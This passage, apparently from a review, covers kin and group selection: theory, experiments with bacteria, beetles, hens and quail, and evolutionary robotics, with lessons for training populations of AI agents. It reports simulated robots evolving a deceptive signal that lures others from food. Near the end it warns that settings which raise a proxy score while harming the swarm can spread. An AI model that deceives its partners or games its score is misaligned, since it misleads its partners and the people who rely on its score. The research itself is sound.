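Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as a distinct process and challenged supporters of kin selection to derive the same result. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) derived the same exact condition in *Group selection and kin selection*. When splits and migration are very rare, all members of a group descend from one ancestor by the time the group competes, so relatedness is 1. They then changed the life cycle so that all adults reproduce at once and die, and every group divides in each generation. This lowers relatedness below 1, but the condition keeps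 the same form, with 2n times the migration rate as its last term, where n is group size. With twenty groups of ten and a migration rate of 5 per cent, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) must exceed 2.5.

### Who competes with whom

Lehmann and colleagues attribute the success of helping in both models to competition between groups across the whole population. When individuals compete for places near where they were born, helpers tend to compete with the relatives they have just helped. In one standard model, where each generation dies as the next is born, this competition cancels the benefit of helping entirely.

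Something similar can happen between groups. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) points out that most group selection models, including Traulsen and Nowak's, let every group compete equally with every other. But if a group of helpers defeats its neighbour, replaces it with a copy of itself and then competes with that copy, one group of helpers has to lose, and helping gains nothing. The same would happen in a training program that always matched a winning team against its own copies.

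### Models with a continuous range of groups

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups become uniform partly by chance. Another family of models removes chance by letting the number and size of groups go to infinity. Luo introduced the basic version, and Luo and Mattingly then analysed it rigorously. A group is described only by x, its share of helpers, and the model tracks how common each value of x is. Cooney extended it to payoffs from two-player games. When the benefits of helping simply add up, his equation is

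∂f/∂t = c ∂/∂x[x(1 − x)f] + λ(b − c)f(x − x̄)

where f is the density of groups at each x and x̄ is the average share of helpers. The first term moves every mixed group towards fewer helpers. The second multiplies groups with more helpers than average and thins out the rest. The parameter λ combines the relative rate of group reproduction with the strength of selection between groups compared with selection inside them, as *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) sets out.

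Helping survives only if λ is above a threshold, which we can find by looking at groups that consist almost entirely of helpers. In such a group, the few selfish members increase at rate c. Any group that is still nearly pure much later must have started even purer, and if the groups start evenly spread over all values of x, the supply of such groups shrinks at rate c. Meanwhile, nearly pure groups outgrow all-selfish ones at rate λ(b − c). So helping survives if

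λ(b − c) > c

In the orchard, b − c is 4 and c is 1, so λ must exceed 0.25. The average share of helpers then settles at 1 − c/[λ(b − c)], which is 0.50 when λ is 0.5 and 0.75 when λ is 1.

The threshold is higher if few of the starting groups are nearly pure. If none are, as with the two sealed groups of 8 and 2 helpers, no amount of competition between groups is enough in this model. A developer would have to keep creating nearly pure groups, through matchmaking or by founding each group from very few agents.

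This dependence on nearly pure groups also explains the shortfall that Cooney found when the best groups are mixed. For example, if a fraction x of a group's members help and its average score is 3x − 2x², the score peaks at 1.125 when three quarters help and falls to 1 when all do. Mixed groups lose helpers over time, and the nearly pure groups have to replace them, so in the long run the nearly pure groups must grow at least as fast as the population on average. Even when λ is enormous, the population's average score therefore can't stay above 1, and the population settles where half the agents help, because groups with that mix also score 1. Cooperation dies out when the best mix is half and half because an all-helper group then scores no better than an all-selfish one.

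The shortfall doesn't occur in every task. In *Beneficial laggards*, Boza and Számadó simulated tasks that need a minimum number of contributors and found that groups could settle into a stable mix of contributors and free riders. According to Cooney, selection in their simulations favours the best mix. One difference is that an agent in these tasks can gain by supplying the last missing contribution, so selection inside the group doesn't always favour free riding. Whether a developer should expect a shortfall therefore depends on both the task and the strength of group competition.

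These continuous models also usually assume that a group's reproduction rate depends only on its own members. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) instead models groups as competing in pairs, which is closer to training agents through matches between teams.

### Repeated interaction and group competition together

Helpers can also protect themselves through reciprocity, responding to how others behave, as tit-for-tat does. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue that reciprocity and competition between groups work well together to support cooperation, but that neither does so reliably alone. Other researchers later tried the idea on language-model agents.

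The model has 40 groups of 24 individuals, who play a game in pairs. Each player has an endowment. The first mover gives any part of it to the second, and the gift is doubled. The second mover then gives something back, which is also doubled. An individual's strategy is an opening gift and a rule for how much to give in response to the partner's last gift. Individuals with an escalating rule give more than they received where possible, and those with a de-escalating rule give less.

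The simulations compare three scenarios. In the first, pairs from the same group play repeatedly and groups don't compete. In the second, individuals play once with a member of their own group and once with an outsider, and paired groups sometimes compete, with the richer group more likely to win. The third is the same as the second except that play within groups is repeated. Efferson and colleagues also varied migration, the order of events, the range of possible strategies and other features. They simulated 50 populations for each of the 936 combinations.

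Repeated interaction alone fails because of a strategy called ambiguous reciprocity, which gives more than it received when the partner's gift was small and less when it was large. For example, a player might always give 0.3 of their endowment plus 0.4 times their partner's last gift. Two such players drift towards giving half their endowments, whatever they gave at first.

At first, generous escalating strategies often take over. Everyone then gives the maximum, so how steeply each strategy escalates makes almost no difference, and the steepness drifts randomly. Some degrees of escalation can resist ambiguous strategies, but others very close to them can't. Once the population has drifted to a vulnerable degree, ambiguous strategies invade, de-escalating strategies replace those, and cooperation collapses. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Cooperation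 lasted only when the model excluded ambiguous strategies from the start.

Group competition alone worked only under narrow conditions. Migration had to be at the lower of the two rates, which still moved 8 of the 24 members every generation. The richer group had to be very likely to win. Migration also had to come before play, because individuals who move after playing take their gains with them, and a group of helpers then competes without the resources it produced.

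Without group competition, the order of events had the opposite effect. Migration after play helped cooperation slightly, because helpers were less likely to compete for offspring with the individuals they had just helped. So if a developer reshuffles agents between scoring and copying, more mixing may be harmful or safe, depending on whether the scores go with the agents or stay with the group.

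Cooperation evolved across a much wider range of conditions when repeated play and group competition operated together, including many in which 16 of 24 members migrated. Repetition makes mutual generosity profitable, and group competition removes groups in which it has begun to break down. Differences between groups could be small, accounting for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies. Helping regardless of the partner's behaviour would need much larger differences, because Hamilton's rule requires a relatedness of one half if a gift costs 1 and gives the partner 2.

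Individuals evolved to open generously and escalate with members of their own group, and to open low and de-escalate with outsiders. A developer who used this combination might therefore get agents that cooperate well with team-mates and badly with everyone else.

Efferson and colleagues ran a one-shot version of the game with members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. Each player received five kina, about half of a high daily wage for informal labour, and knew only which group their partner belonged to. First movers gave more to their own group; the odds of a higher gift were about six times as great as with the other group. Second movers stated in advance what they would return for every possible gift. They escalated with their own group and de-escalated with the other, as the joint scenario predicts.

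The experiment fits the joint scenario better than either of the others, but it is weaker evidence about how the behaviour arose. The participants had grown up learning local norms about how to treat insiders and outsiders, and that learning could produce the same pattern. The two groups lived about 30 km apart and nobody remembered any hostility between them, so the result at least doesn't depend on a recent feud.

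The paper seems to have no published rebuttal, but other theoretical work points in a different direction. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* finds that strong altruism that starts out rare can spread at realistic group sizes and migration rates if it is conditional on what others do. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, reports that repeated interaction can be enough without groups. His players cooperate or defect based on the last one or two rounds. With 1,000 players and a 1 per cent chance of mutation at each update, strategies with a memory of two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in nearly every game he tried, but populations of 100 often failed to reach it.

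Nowak's explanation also involves drift. Cooperation usually breaks down when reciprocating strategies become too lenient, which allows defectors to spread. In a large population, frequent mutation maintains a varied mix of strategies that slows this breakdown, but in a small population it makes cooperation less stable.

The two models differ in ways that could explain their different conclusions. Nowak's players can't give intermediate amounts, so what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity doesn't arise. He also studies one large population, whereas theirs is made up of small groups. Nowak's result suggests that developers should test population size and mutation rate before concluding that repeated interaction has failed and that they need competition between groups. But it doesn't show that frequent mutation would save cooperation when agents can vary how much they help, as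 they can in many training environments.

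## Experiments with bacteria, beetles and hens

Biologists have tested these ideas on living populations. They divide a population into groups, then either let the groups grow at different rates or choose which groups breed.

### Bacteria that share a resistance signal

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered two strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Cells of one strain, the producers, release a small molecule that passes into neighbouring cells and switches on a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Non-producers carry the same resistance gene but don't make the molecule, so they get the protection without the burden of making it. The only other difference between the strains is a fluorescent marker that let the researchers count the producers.

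In each of 21 trials, the researchers grew twelve cultures, ranging from no producers to all producers, in the antibiotic for 12 to 13 hours. Non-producers grew faster than producers in the mixed cultures, whatever the starting mix, but cultures that started with more producers ended up larger (correlation 0.988). When the researchers pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures, the producers' overall share rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points across the 19 trials in which they measured it. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and the Price equation predicts the rise from the growth of the separate cultures.

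In that experiment the researchers had made the cultures unequal by hand. Next they let chance create the differences. They diluted an even mixture of the two strains so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only a few cells. These founders multiplied without the antibiotic, and their descendants then spent 12 hours in it before the researchers pooled all the wells. The producers' overall share rose, provided that the average number of founders per well was small enough.

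As in the haystack model, chance picked only the founders of each group. By the time the antibiotic arrived, each well held many copies of each founder, so two cells from the same well often descended from the same founder. If a well has k founders, the variance in its share of producers is 1/k of the total, and F (the share of all variation that lies between groups) is the average of 1/k over the occupied wells. The table gives the resulting values for an even mixture at four of the founding numbers the researchers tried.

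| Average founders per well | F | Occupied wells with only one strain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.51 | 46% |
| 4.8 | 0.27 | 17% |
| 9.6 | 0.12 | 2% |
| 19.2 | 0.06 | under 0.1% |

Finally, the researchers repeated the cycle, using each pool as the starting mixture for the next round. They began with 10 per cent producers and an average of two to three founders per well. With an average of 2.5 founders, about 7 of the 288 wells should contain only producers, 57 both strains, 200 only non-producers and 24 no bacteria. Those few producer-rich wells were enough to raise producers to more than 95 per cent of the population after five rounds, so the ratio of producers to non-producers nearly tripled per round on average. The experiment stopped there, so it doesn't show how producers would fare against new kinds of non-producer that might arise by mutation over a longer period.

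The timing of the pooling also matters. Chuang and colleagues point out that if the cultures grow until they stop on their own, a culture with 20 per cent producers reaches about the same size as one with 80 per cent. The groups then contribute equally to the pool, and the reversal disappears.

Producers of a natural public good also increase their share only temporarily. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* releases pyoverdine, a molecule that captures scarce iron. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* describes how groups with more producers grow faster at first, which raises the producers' overall share. As pyoverdine accumulates, extra amounts help less and less, until iron no longer limits growth and the groups with more producers lose their advantage.

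Very small founding groups can even favour help that kills the helper. In *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, researchers engineered *E. coli* cells that die when they meet an antibiotic and release an enzyme that breaks it down. A competing strain is also vulnerable to the antibiotic but releases no enzyme. Each group grows from one or two cells, so most of the cells saved by a death are close copies of the cell that died. In Fletcher and Doebeli's thought experiment, selection favours suicidal help even without kinship, but common descent brings helpers together much more easily.

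### Beetles selected by the size of their group

In the bacterial experiments, how much each group contributed depended on its own growth. Michael Wade instead chose which groups would breed. *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade, 1976) describes his experiment with flour beetles, which live and breed in containers of flour. Every 37 days he counted the adults in each population. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations from the largest groups, and in another from the smallest. A further series, without selection between groups, showed the effect of selection among individuals alone.

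The groups diverged within three or four generations. According to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the populations selected for large size averaged 178 adults and those selected for small size averaged 20. Wade found that the control populations fell from over 200 adults to about 50 over the same period. Selecting large groups therefore mostly prevented a decline that selection among individuals would otherwise have caused.

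Part of the explanation is cannibalism, since a beetle that eats eggs gains food but shrinks its group. ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual* reports that egg cannibalism evolved in the groups that Wade selected for small size. Selection between groups favours whatever raises the group's score, so it can favour cannibalism instead of helping when the score rewards small populations.

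Wade's groups also didn't need to consist of relatives. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of livestock breeding, reports that group selection worked in both directions even though Wade had formed the groups at random, while selection of individuals was not effective. This fits the earlier calculation, in which helpers spread even in random groups once the program scored every agent by its group's average. But beetles could still outbreed their companions during the 37 days, and the control populations suggest that this competition was strong.

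### Hens from the best cages

Egg producers kept hens in shared cages, where the birds could peck one another to death. The industry usually dealt with this by trimming their beaks. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, thought breeding could solve the problem instead. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes the programme he began in 1982. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. An unselected control line, with about as many breeding birds, lived one to a cage.

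In the second generation, 68 per cent of the caged hens died within a year. By the sixth, 8.8 per cent did, close to the 9.1 per cent among the control hens. Most of the improvement had come by the third generation. Average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year.

Most of the extra eggs came from hens surviving longer. Living hens also laid more often, on 68 per cent of days instead of 52, but even at the old rate a hen that lived for 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs. The control hens lived alone, so their death rate is a benchmark for hens that other birds can't peck. It doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages.

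Housing sisters together made selection much more effective. The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* describes the families as half-sisters, whose relatedness is about one quarter. The share of inherited variation that lies between cages is F = r + (1 − r)/n, where r is relatedness and n is the number of hens in a cage. In cages of nine, this share is about a third for half-sisters, compared with a ninth for random groups. Muir's experiment is therefore as much an example of kin selection as of group selection.

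The speed of the response still surprised many breeders, because they were used to treating egg-laying as a property of the individual hen. In *Group selection and social evolution in domesticated animals*, Wade, Bijma and colleagues (2010) divide the inherited influences on such a trait into direct effects, from the animal's own genes, and indirect effects, from the genes of its group-mates. A hen's genes can therefore affect how many eggs other hens lay. In a cage of nine, a hen that tends to peck can harm up to eight companions, and all of that harm lowers the cage's egg total. Selecting whole cages therefore favours hens that leave their companions alone, even if those hens lay no more eggs than before.

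### Breeding from the best individuals

The popular version of the hen experiment includes a second line of birds. Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016) says, in its introduction to an interview with Muir, that he bred from the most productive hen in each cage and got a strain so aggressive that only three of nine birds in a cage survived. ScienceBlog repeats the story. Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order* instead describes one cage of average hens and another of the most productive layers from different cages.

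Muir's summary of the programme matches neither version, since it mentions only the selected line and the unselected control. In the interview, Muir also says that nobody could tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg. Breeders who wanted individual records therefore tested hens in single cages, where an aggressive hen had no others to attack, and made little progress. He demonstrated his results using a poultry company's birds, without trimming their beaks, so the famous second line may be a retelling of this comparison with commercial hens.

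The Christian Science Monitor reports death rates of 4 per cent for Muir's birds and 40 per cent for commercial ones. The commercial birds had different ancestors, so breeding from the best individuals might not explain the whole difference. To avoid the same problem in crops, *Group Selection has the Potential to Increase Yield and Resource Use Efficiency*, a study of cereals, recommends starting every line from the same genetic material, then choosing groups at random in one line and selecting individuals in another.

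*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an experiment with Japanese quail that comes closer to this standard. Researchers selected two lines for weight at six weeks, with limited access to food. In one line they counted only a bird's estimated genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effect on its companions. After 23 cycles, the second line had gained about half a gram per hatch, with an uncertainty about half that size. The first line had gained no weight, and more of its birds were dying. The best individual competitors apparently grew by limiting their companions' growth, so the benefit disappeared once all the birds in a group were like them.

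Plants and beetles have shown a similar effect. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000) reports that selecting plants for large leaf area produced plants with smaller leaves, and that selecting beetles likely to leave their population produced lines that left less often.

The researchers produced the successful quail line by crediting each bird for its estimated effect on others rather than by breeding whole groups, and such estimates can be wrong. Muir told Prosocial World that the method needs very accurate genetic measurements and that selecting families had worked better in his own quail. A developer faces a similar choice between copying whole teams, which needs no estimate of who helped whom, and estimating each agent's contribution.

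### Groups that the experimenter imposed

According to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, selection between groups works best when groups are small, their members are closely related, migration between them is rare, and survivors of failed groups do not breed in new ones. Many biologists think these conditions occur together too rarely in nature for group selection to explain much cooperation. Muir said in the interview that he expected to succeed because a breeder can control group size, membership, migration and mating.

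This control helps show that group selection can work. Bashey and Lively (2009) note that researchers in such experiments define what counts as a group's fitness and then measure the evolutionary response, whereas researchers who only observe existing groups can mistake other processes for group selection. But an experiment in which a breeder discards every failing cage can't show how often anything similar happens in the wild.

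Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, found selection between groups effective in every laboratory experiment he reviewed, even when selection within groups opposed it. ScienceBlog describes a 2026 review, with Wade as final author, that searched nearly 3,000 articles and found 280 with solid support for multilevel selection. These counts are good evidence that multilevel selection can occur in many kinds of organism, but they don't measure how strong it usually is.

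The objection to imposed groups matters less for population training, because a developer also decides how groups form and which agents to copy. The harder problem is that the selected agents may do badly when they leave those groups. Muir told Prosocial World that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, had great success with group selection until new owners discarded the lines, complaining that the pigs were "pacifists" that took beatings when mixed with other pigs. Muir was recalling a business decision, not reporting a controlled test, but his account illustrates a gap in the hen experiment. He selected hens for living with their own sisters, which gave them no particular defence against aggressive strangers.

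The experiments also selected inherited traits, and chicks don't inherit what a hen learns during her life. Copying a neural network usually also copies what it learned in earlier rounds, so both helpful and selfish habits can pass directly to the next generation. Between rounds of copying, an agent's own rewards may also teach it to stop helping. Muir's hen experiments and Wade's beetle experiments didn't test whether selection between groups can keep up with such learning.

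## Experiments with evolving robots and simulated organisms

In evolutionary robotics, the researcher can set how much a robot gives up by helping and how much its companions gain. Nobody knows these amounts exactly for a caged hen that doesn't peck. Each robot has a small neural network, and a string of numbers called its genome fixes the strength of every connection. The program starts from random genomes and repeats the usual cycle of scoring, copying and mutation for hundreds of generations. Most of this happens in physics simulations, because real robots would take too long. The networks in the experiments below don't learn during a robot's life, so only inheritance can make helping more or less common, as with the hens.

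### Sharing food at a known cost

Waibel and colleagues tested Hamilton's rule with 200 groups of eight simulated robots. Each group had 60 seconds to push eight food items to the white wall of an arena. A robot's 33 genes set the 33 connections in its neural network. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept or shared the food it delivered. It earned c points for each item it kept. If it shared an item, it earned nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally.

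After ten trials, the program copied genomes in proportion to individual scores across all 1,600 robots, then formed new groups. Copying did not separately reward group performance, so sharing could survive only through assortment.

The researchers created the assortment by cloning. Eight copies of one genome make a group with a relatedness of 1, and eight genomes drawn at random make a group with a relatedness of 0. For values in between, they mixed sets of clones. In a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third, six robots have two copies of themselves among their seven companions and the other two have one. That makes 14 matches out of a possible 56, a relatedness of 0.25. Proportions of 6:1:1 give about 0.54, and 7:1 gives 0.75. The robots all looked alike and had no memory of past encounters, so they couldn't direct food to their own copies.

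Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and evolved 20 separate populations for each combination over 500 generations. Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and stayed rare wherever it was smaller. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing even at the lowest ratio, 0.01, where the benefit to the other robots was a hundred times the cost to the sharer. Where r equalled c/b, robots shared about half their food on average, as they had at the start, when their genomes were random. The populations diverged widely in these cases, as expected if selection favours neither sharing nor keeping food.

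The researchers avoided a cost of zero because unrelated robots would then have gained nothing by delivering food, whether they kept or shared it, and many populations would have died out without collecting any.

Hamilton's rule held even though the robots' genetics broke several assumptions of simple models, such as that each mutation has a small effect and acts independently of other genes. When the researchers mutated 4,000 evolved robots in each of two treatments, at least 40 per cent of the mutations changed a robot's foraging by more than a quarter. In nearly six cases out of ten, a mutation's effect depended on which variant the robot carried elsewhere in its genome. Some genes also affected both sharing and foraging. In one treatment, 432 mutations significantly changed how much a robot shared, and 189 of these also changed how well it foraged. This evidence is useful to developers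 because a neural network is unlikely to have a single weight that controls helping.

The payoffs were much simpler than the genetics. Benefits were additive by design, so the experiment could not test van Veelen's objection to the rule. The paper also calls each robot's score its inclusive fitness, but the score counted only food the robot itself received, not food it gave away. Sharing spread because the robots that received the shared food carried copies of the same genome.

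In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, Winfield (2024) classifies this group's robot work as an abstract model because it represents cooperative animals in general rather than any particular species. This limits what the work can show about ants or bees, but the limitation matters less for population training, which, like the robot experiments, copies networks according to their scores.

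### Clones or strangers, individuals or colonies

In the food-sharing experiment, selection always acted on individuals. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had earlier varied the make-up of the groups and the level of selection separately (*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, 2007). They placed colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison.

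Each robot could also switch on a blue light, which used no energy but could attract other robots. At most eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that lit up beside the food risked being pushed away from it.

A colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Under individual selection, the program bred from the best 200 of the 1,000 robots. Under colony selection, it bred from all 200 robots in the best 20 colonies. Floreano and colleagues ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations, and ran it again with the lights disabled as a control.

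| Colony and selection | Foraging with lights disabled | Use of lights when available | Effect of lights on foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, colony selection | Best | Near food in 12 runs, near poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones, individual selection | Intermediate | Near food or poison | Better |
| Unrelated, colony selection | Worst | Near food or poison | Better |
| Unrelated, individual selection | Intermediate | Away from food | Worse |

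Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved a deceptive signal, and their colonies did worse than colonies that couldn't signal. Floreano and colleagues suggest how this began. Early robots flashed at random. Because they gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, so robots that moved towards blue light found food more often. Once that response was common, a robot could draw others away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots still tended to approach blue light after 500 generations, though the attraction was weakening.

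Cloning and colony selection each prevented this outcome. In a colony of clones, every robot carries the same genome, so the program passes on the same genes whichever robot it picks. In an unrelated colony under colony selection, a robot that attracts others may lose food, but it is as likely to become a parent as any colony-mate, and the gain to its colony can only improve its chances.

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a review by Floreano and Keller (2010), states that theory predicts altruism only among relatives. That claim needs qualifying, because unrelated robots had already evolved a signal that reduced how much food they got, though only when the program stopped selecting on each robot's food intake.

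Combining clones with colony selection produced more signalling than either alone. In runs where robots had evolved to signal near the poison, clones under colony selection lit up 82 per cent of the time when they detected it. Clones under individual selection did so 18 per cent of the time, and unrelated robots under colony selection did so 24 per cent of the time.

More signalling didn't always mean a better system. Among clones under colony selection, colonies that signalled near food averaged about 260 points and those that signalled near poison about 197, but none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. Switching to food signalling at first lowers a colony's score, because a robot that signals at food drives away colony-mates that still avoid blue light. Four populations did switch where poison signalling was weaker: three of clones under individual selection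 and one of unrelated robots under colony selection.

### Where team selection slows progress

The control runs show a disadvantage of selecting whole teams. The robots had no lights to use, so they mainly had to find the food and stay there. Unrelated robots under colony selection did this significantly worse than robots in any other treatment. Floreano and colleagues attributed the differences to how efficiently each treatment selected good robots.

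A rough calculation suggests why. If a robot's score depends only on its own genome and luck, the average score of ten unrelated robots varies only about a third as much as the score of a single robot (one divided by the square root of ten). Parents chosen from the best fifth of colonies therefore exceed the population average by about a third as much as parents chosen from the best fifth of individuals. Because selection also depends on a robot's companions, some good robots are lost and some bad ones become parents.

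Clones avoid this problem. A good genome raises the score of all ten robots, and averaging ten copies cancels out much of the luck, so colony selection can identify good genomes more accurately. But the program tries only 100 different genomes per generation instead of 1,000.

Under colony selection, the program pooled the robots from the winning colonies and bred from random pairs. For colonies of unrelated robots, it then distributed the offspring at random. A colony that succeeded because of its particular mix of robots therefore couldn't pass that mix on, as it could have if the program had copied whole colonies.

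In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested the same four combinations of team composition and selection level on three tasks in which ten robots pushed tokens to a wall. A single robot could move a small token, which earned a point for that robot alone. A large token needed at least two robots and earned a point for every member of the team. One task had only small tokens, another only large ones, and the third both. The best combination depended on how much cooperation the task required.

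They surveyed earlier work and found that most engineers had used teams of clones and selected whole teams, while many others had used unrelated robots and selected individuals. Only a handful of studies had tried the remaining combinations, and few researchers explained their choice of selection level. The comparison was needed because, when a cloned team cooperated well, it was hard to tell whether the cloning or the team selection was responsible.

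Floreano and Keller report that when the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 runs. This wasn't a social dilemma, since a robot had no other way to earn points. When the arena held both large and small tokens, unrelated robots always specialised in small ones, which gave the pusher the same single point as a large one and were easier to move. Clones mostly pushed the large tokens, which were worth ten points to the team instead of one, although each robot could have earned more for itself by pushing small ones.

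A developer should first check whether helping conflicts with an agent's own score. If it doesn't, helpers don't need the protection of selecting teams of unrelated agents, and the control runs in the signalling experiment suggest that this method can be slow. If it does, making each team from clones lets the developer select whole teams without that loss of accuracy.

These token experiments left out tasks in which members need different skills. Engineers have often preferred mixed teams for such tasks, but Waibel and colleagues point out that robots with identical genomes can also come to behave differently, as the cells of one body do, because they start in different conditions or learn different things.

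### Rescuing a stuck partner

Paired robots behave in the same way when helping means freeing a stuck partner. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) simulated two robots that collected food in the same arena. Sometimes a robot got stuck. It could eventually break free by itself, but it got free five times faster if its partner came close and waited, which took time the partner could have spent collecting food.

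A stuck robot needed about 2,000 time steps on average to free itself, and about 400 with help. Rescue therefore saved it about 1,600 steps and took the partner about 400, plus the time to get there.

André and Nolfi paired each robot either with a clone or with random partners, and ran ten simulations of 500 generations for each pairing. They also tested the robots with an invisible partner to measure how often they would free a stuck partner by accident. The best clones freed a visible partner at about four times the accidental rate, while the best robots from random pairs freed one at less than a sixth of that rate. The robots from random pairs had evolved to avoid stuck partners, probably because a robot that hits an immobile object has trouble getting away.

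The same experiment also tested reciprocity, which is another way to protect helpers according to the earlier theory. André and Nolfi gave each robot an extra input that recorded how often its partner had rescued it, so a robot could in principle help only partners that had helped it. After 2,000 generations with unrelated partners, the robots helped no more than before, and the help they did give didn't depend on the partner's record.

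The networks could reciprocate: when André and Nolfi rewarded robots directly for helping only helpful partners, they bred an efficient reciprocator. Like tit-for-tat, it couldn't spread when very rare but could once it was common enough. When they added about one reciprocator per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations.

Reciprocity never arose unaided because too many genes had to change. The reciprocators that André and Nolfi bred to resemble a selfish robot as closely as possible still differed from it at 25 places in the genome on average, and at 15 in the closest case. Half-formed reciprocators did badly because some focused so much on their partner that they collected little food, while others collided with their partner and couldn't separate. Mathematical models usually allow a single mutation to turn a selfish player into a reciprocator, and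 when André and Nolfi made the same assumption, reciprocity evolved in their calculations too.

Robot populations that began with unconditional helpers quickly stopped helping once partners were unrelated, before any robot had evolved to help selectively. A developer who trains agents among their own copies and then mixes them with strangers could see the same decline. Reciprocity does exist in nature, and André and Nolfi don't claim that it can never evolve. Their results suggest that a developer who wants reciprocity should seed the population with working reciprocators, or reward it directly at first.

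### Feeding offspring without a fitness score

In all these experiments, a program scored the robots and picked the parents. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) removed the score in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*. Up to 2,500 agents moved around a grid where plants grew, and each agent's neural network stayed fixed for life. An agent gained energy by eating and died when its energy ran out. An agent with enough energy could produce one offspring with a slightly altered copy of its network. Which networks spread depended only on which agents survived and reproduced.

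An agent could also give a meal to a neighbour. A meal provided 20 units of energy and producing an offspring took 30, so a parent that gave a meal to its young gave up two thirds of the energy needed to produce another offspring. Agents received information about which of the others in view were infants and which were their own offspring, but they got no reward for feeding either.

Taylor-Davies and colleagues made infants get less energy from food, sometimes fail when they tried to eat, or sometimes fail when they tried to move. They ran 20 simulations at each setting. In settings where being fed extended an infant's life more, agents fed one another more and gave a larger share of that food to their own offspring. The researchers measured this preference as the share of feedings that went to offspring minus the share expected if agents had fed whoever was in front of them.

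They then tested two sources of assortment in separate sets of runs. In one, agents could no longer recognise their offspring. In the other, offspring appeared at random places instead of beside their parents, so relatives were less likely to be close together. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much feeding evolved, but random birthplaces weakened it considerably more.

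This evidence is less exact than that from the food-sharing test. The estimated benefit of being fed explained only about a quarter of the variation in feeding (measured on a logarithmic scale). The estimate compares the lifespans of fed and unfed infants. It is probably too high, because infants that die early have less time to be fed. Taylor-Davies and colleagues also assumed that the relatedness of parent and offspring was close to 1, without measuring how similar the offspring was to the rest of the population. They acknowledge that a fuller test of Hamilton's rule would need a continuous measure of relatedness.

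No agent could exploit the recognition system by passing as another agent's offspring, because the simulation always identified offspring correctly. A developer who lets agents recognise kin by a visible mark would have to check whether selfish agents can also acquire it.

### Clones in current swarm robotics

Some researchers still start from the combination that worked best in the 2007 experiment. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved pairs of simulated robots that shared a genome, and selected them by the pair's average time on a patch of food. He chose this design because earlier work had found it favours communication. Each robot could detect the food only by driving over it, but could send a simple signal whose direction the other could sense.

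Even so, only two of the three runs evolved a signal that the partner used. In one, a robot signalled almost only while it was on the food. In the other, it signalled almost constantly while away from the food and paused at times while on it. The third pair searched without signalling and did about as well as the others. When Montes-Gonzalez gave robots a compass that pointed to the food, signalling disappeared.

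Free riding can't explain the missing signal, because two clones selected as a pair have no conflict of interest. Montes-Gonzalez instead points out that sending a signal is useless if no one responds, and responding is useless if no one sends. Reciprocity faced a similar obstacle. In a larger arena, the clones spent 55 per cent of their time on food in the run with a clear food signal, against 39 per cent in the run without signalling and 23 per cent in the run with the nearly constant signal. Each main condition had three runs, all in simulation, so these results can't show how often each strategy evolves.

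Cloning also has a practical limit. In *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues (2025) describe a swarm of clones as an efficient simplification, because a central program has only one set of network settings to improve. But cloning doesn't work for robots that must keep learning after deployment without a central computer. These robots often send copies of their network settings to nearby robots, sometimes with an estimate of how well they have performed.

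That estimate is a weak point. Calculating each robot's true contribution requires comparing how the swarm performs with every possible subset of its members, over a thousand for ten robots and over a billion for thirty. Designers therefore give each robot a simpler score that it can calculate from what it senses nearby. If that score differs even slightly from the robot's true contribution, settings that raise the score while making the swarm perform worse can spread from robot to robot.

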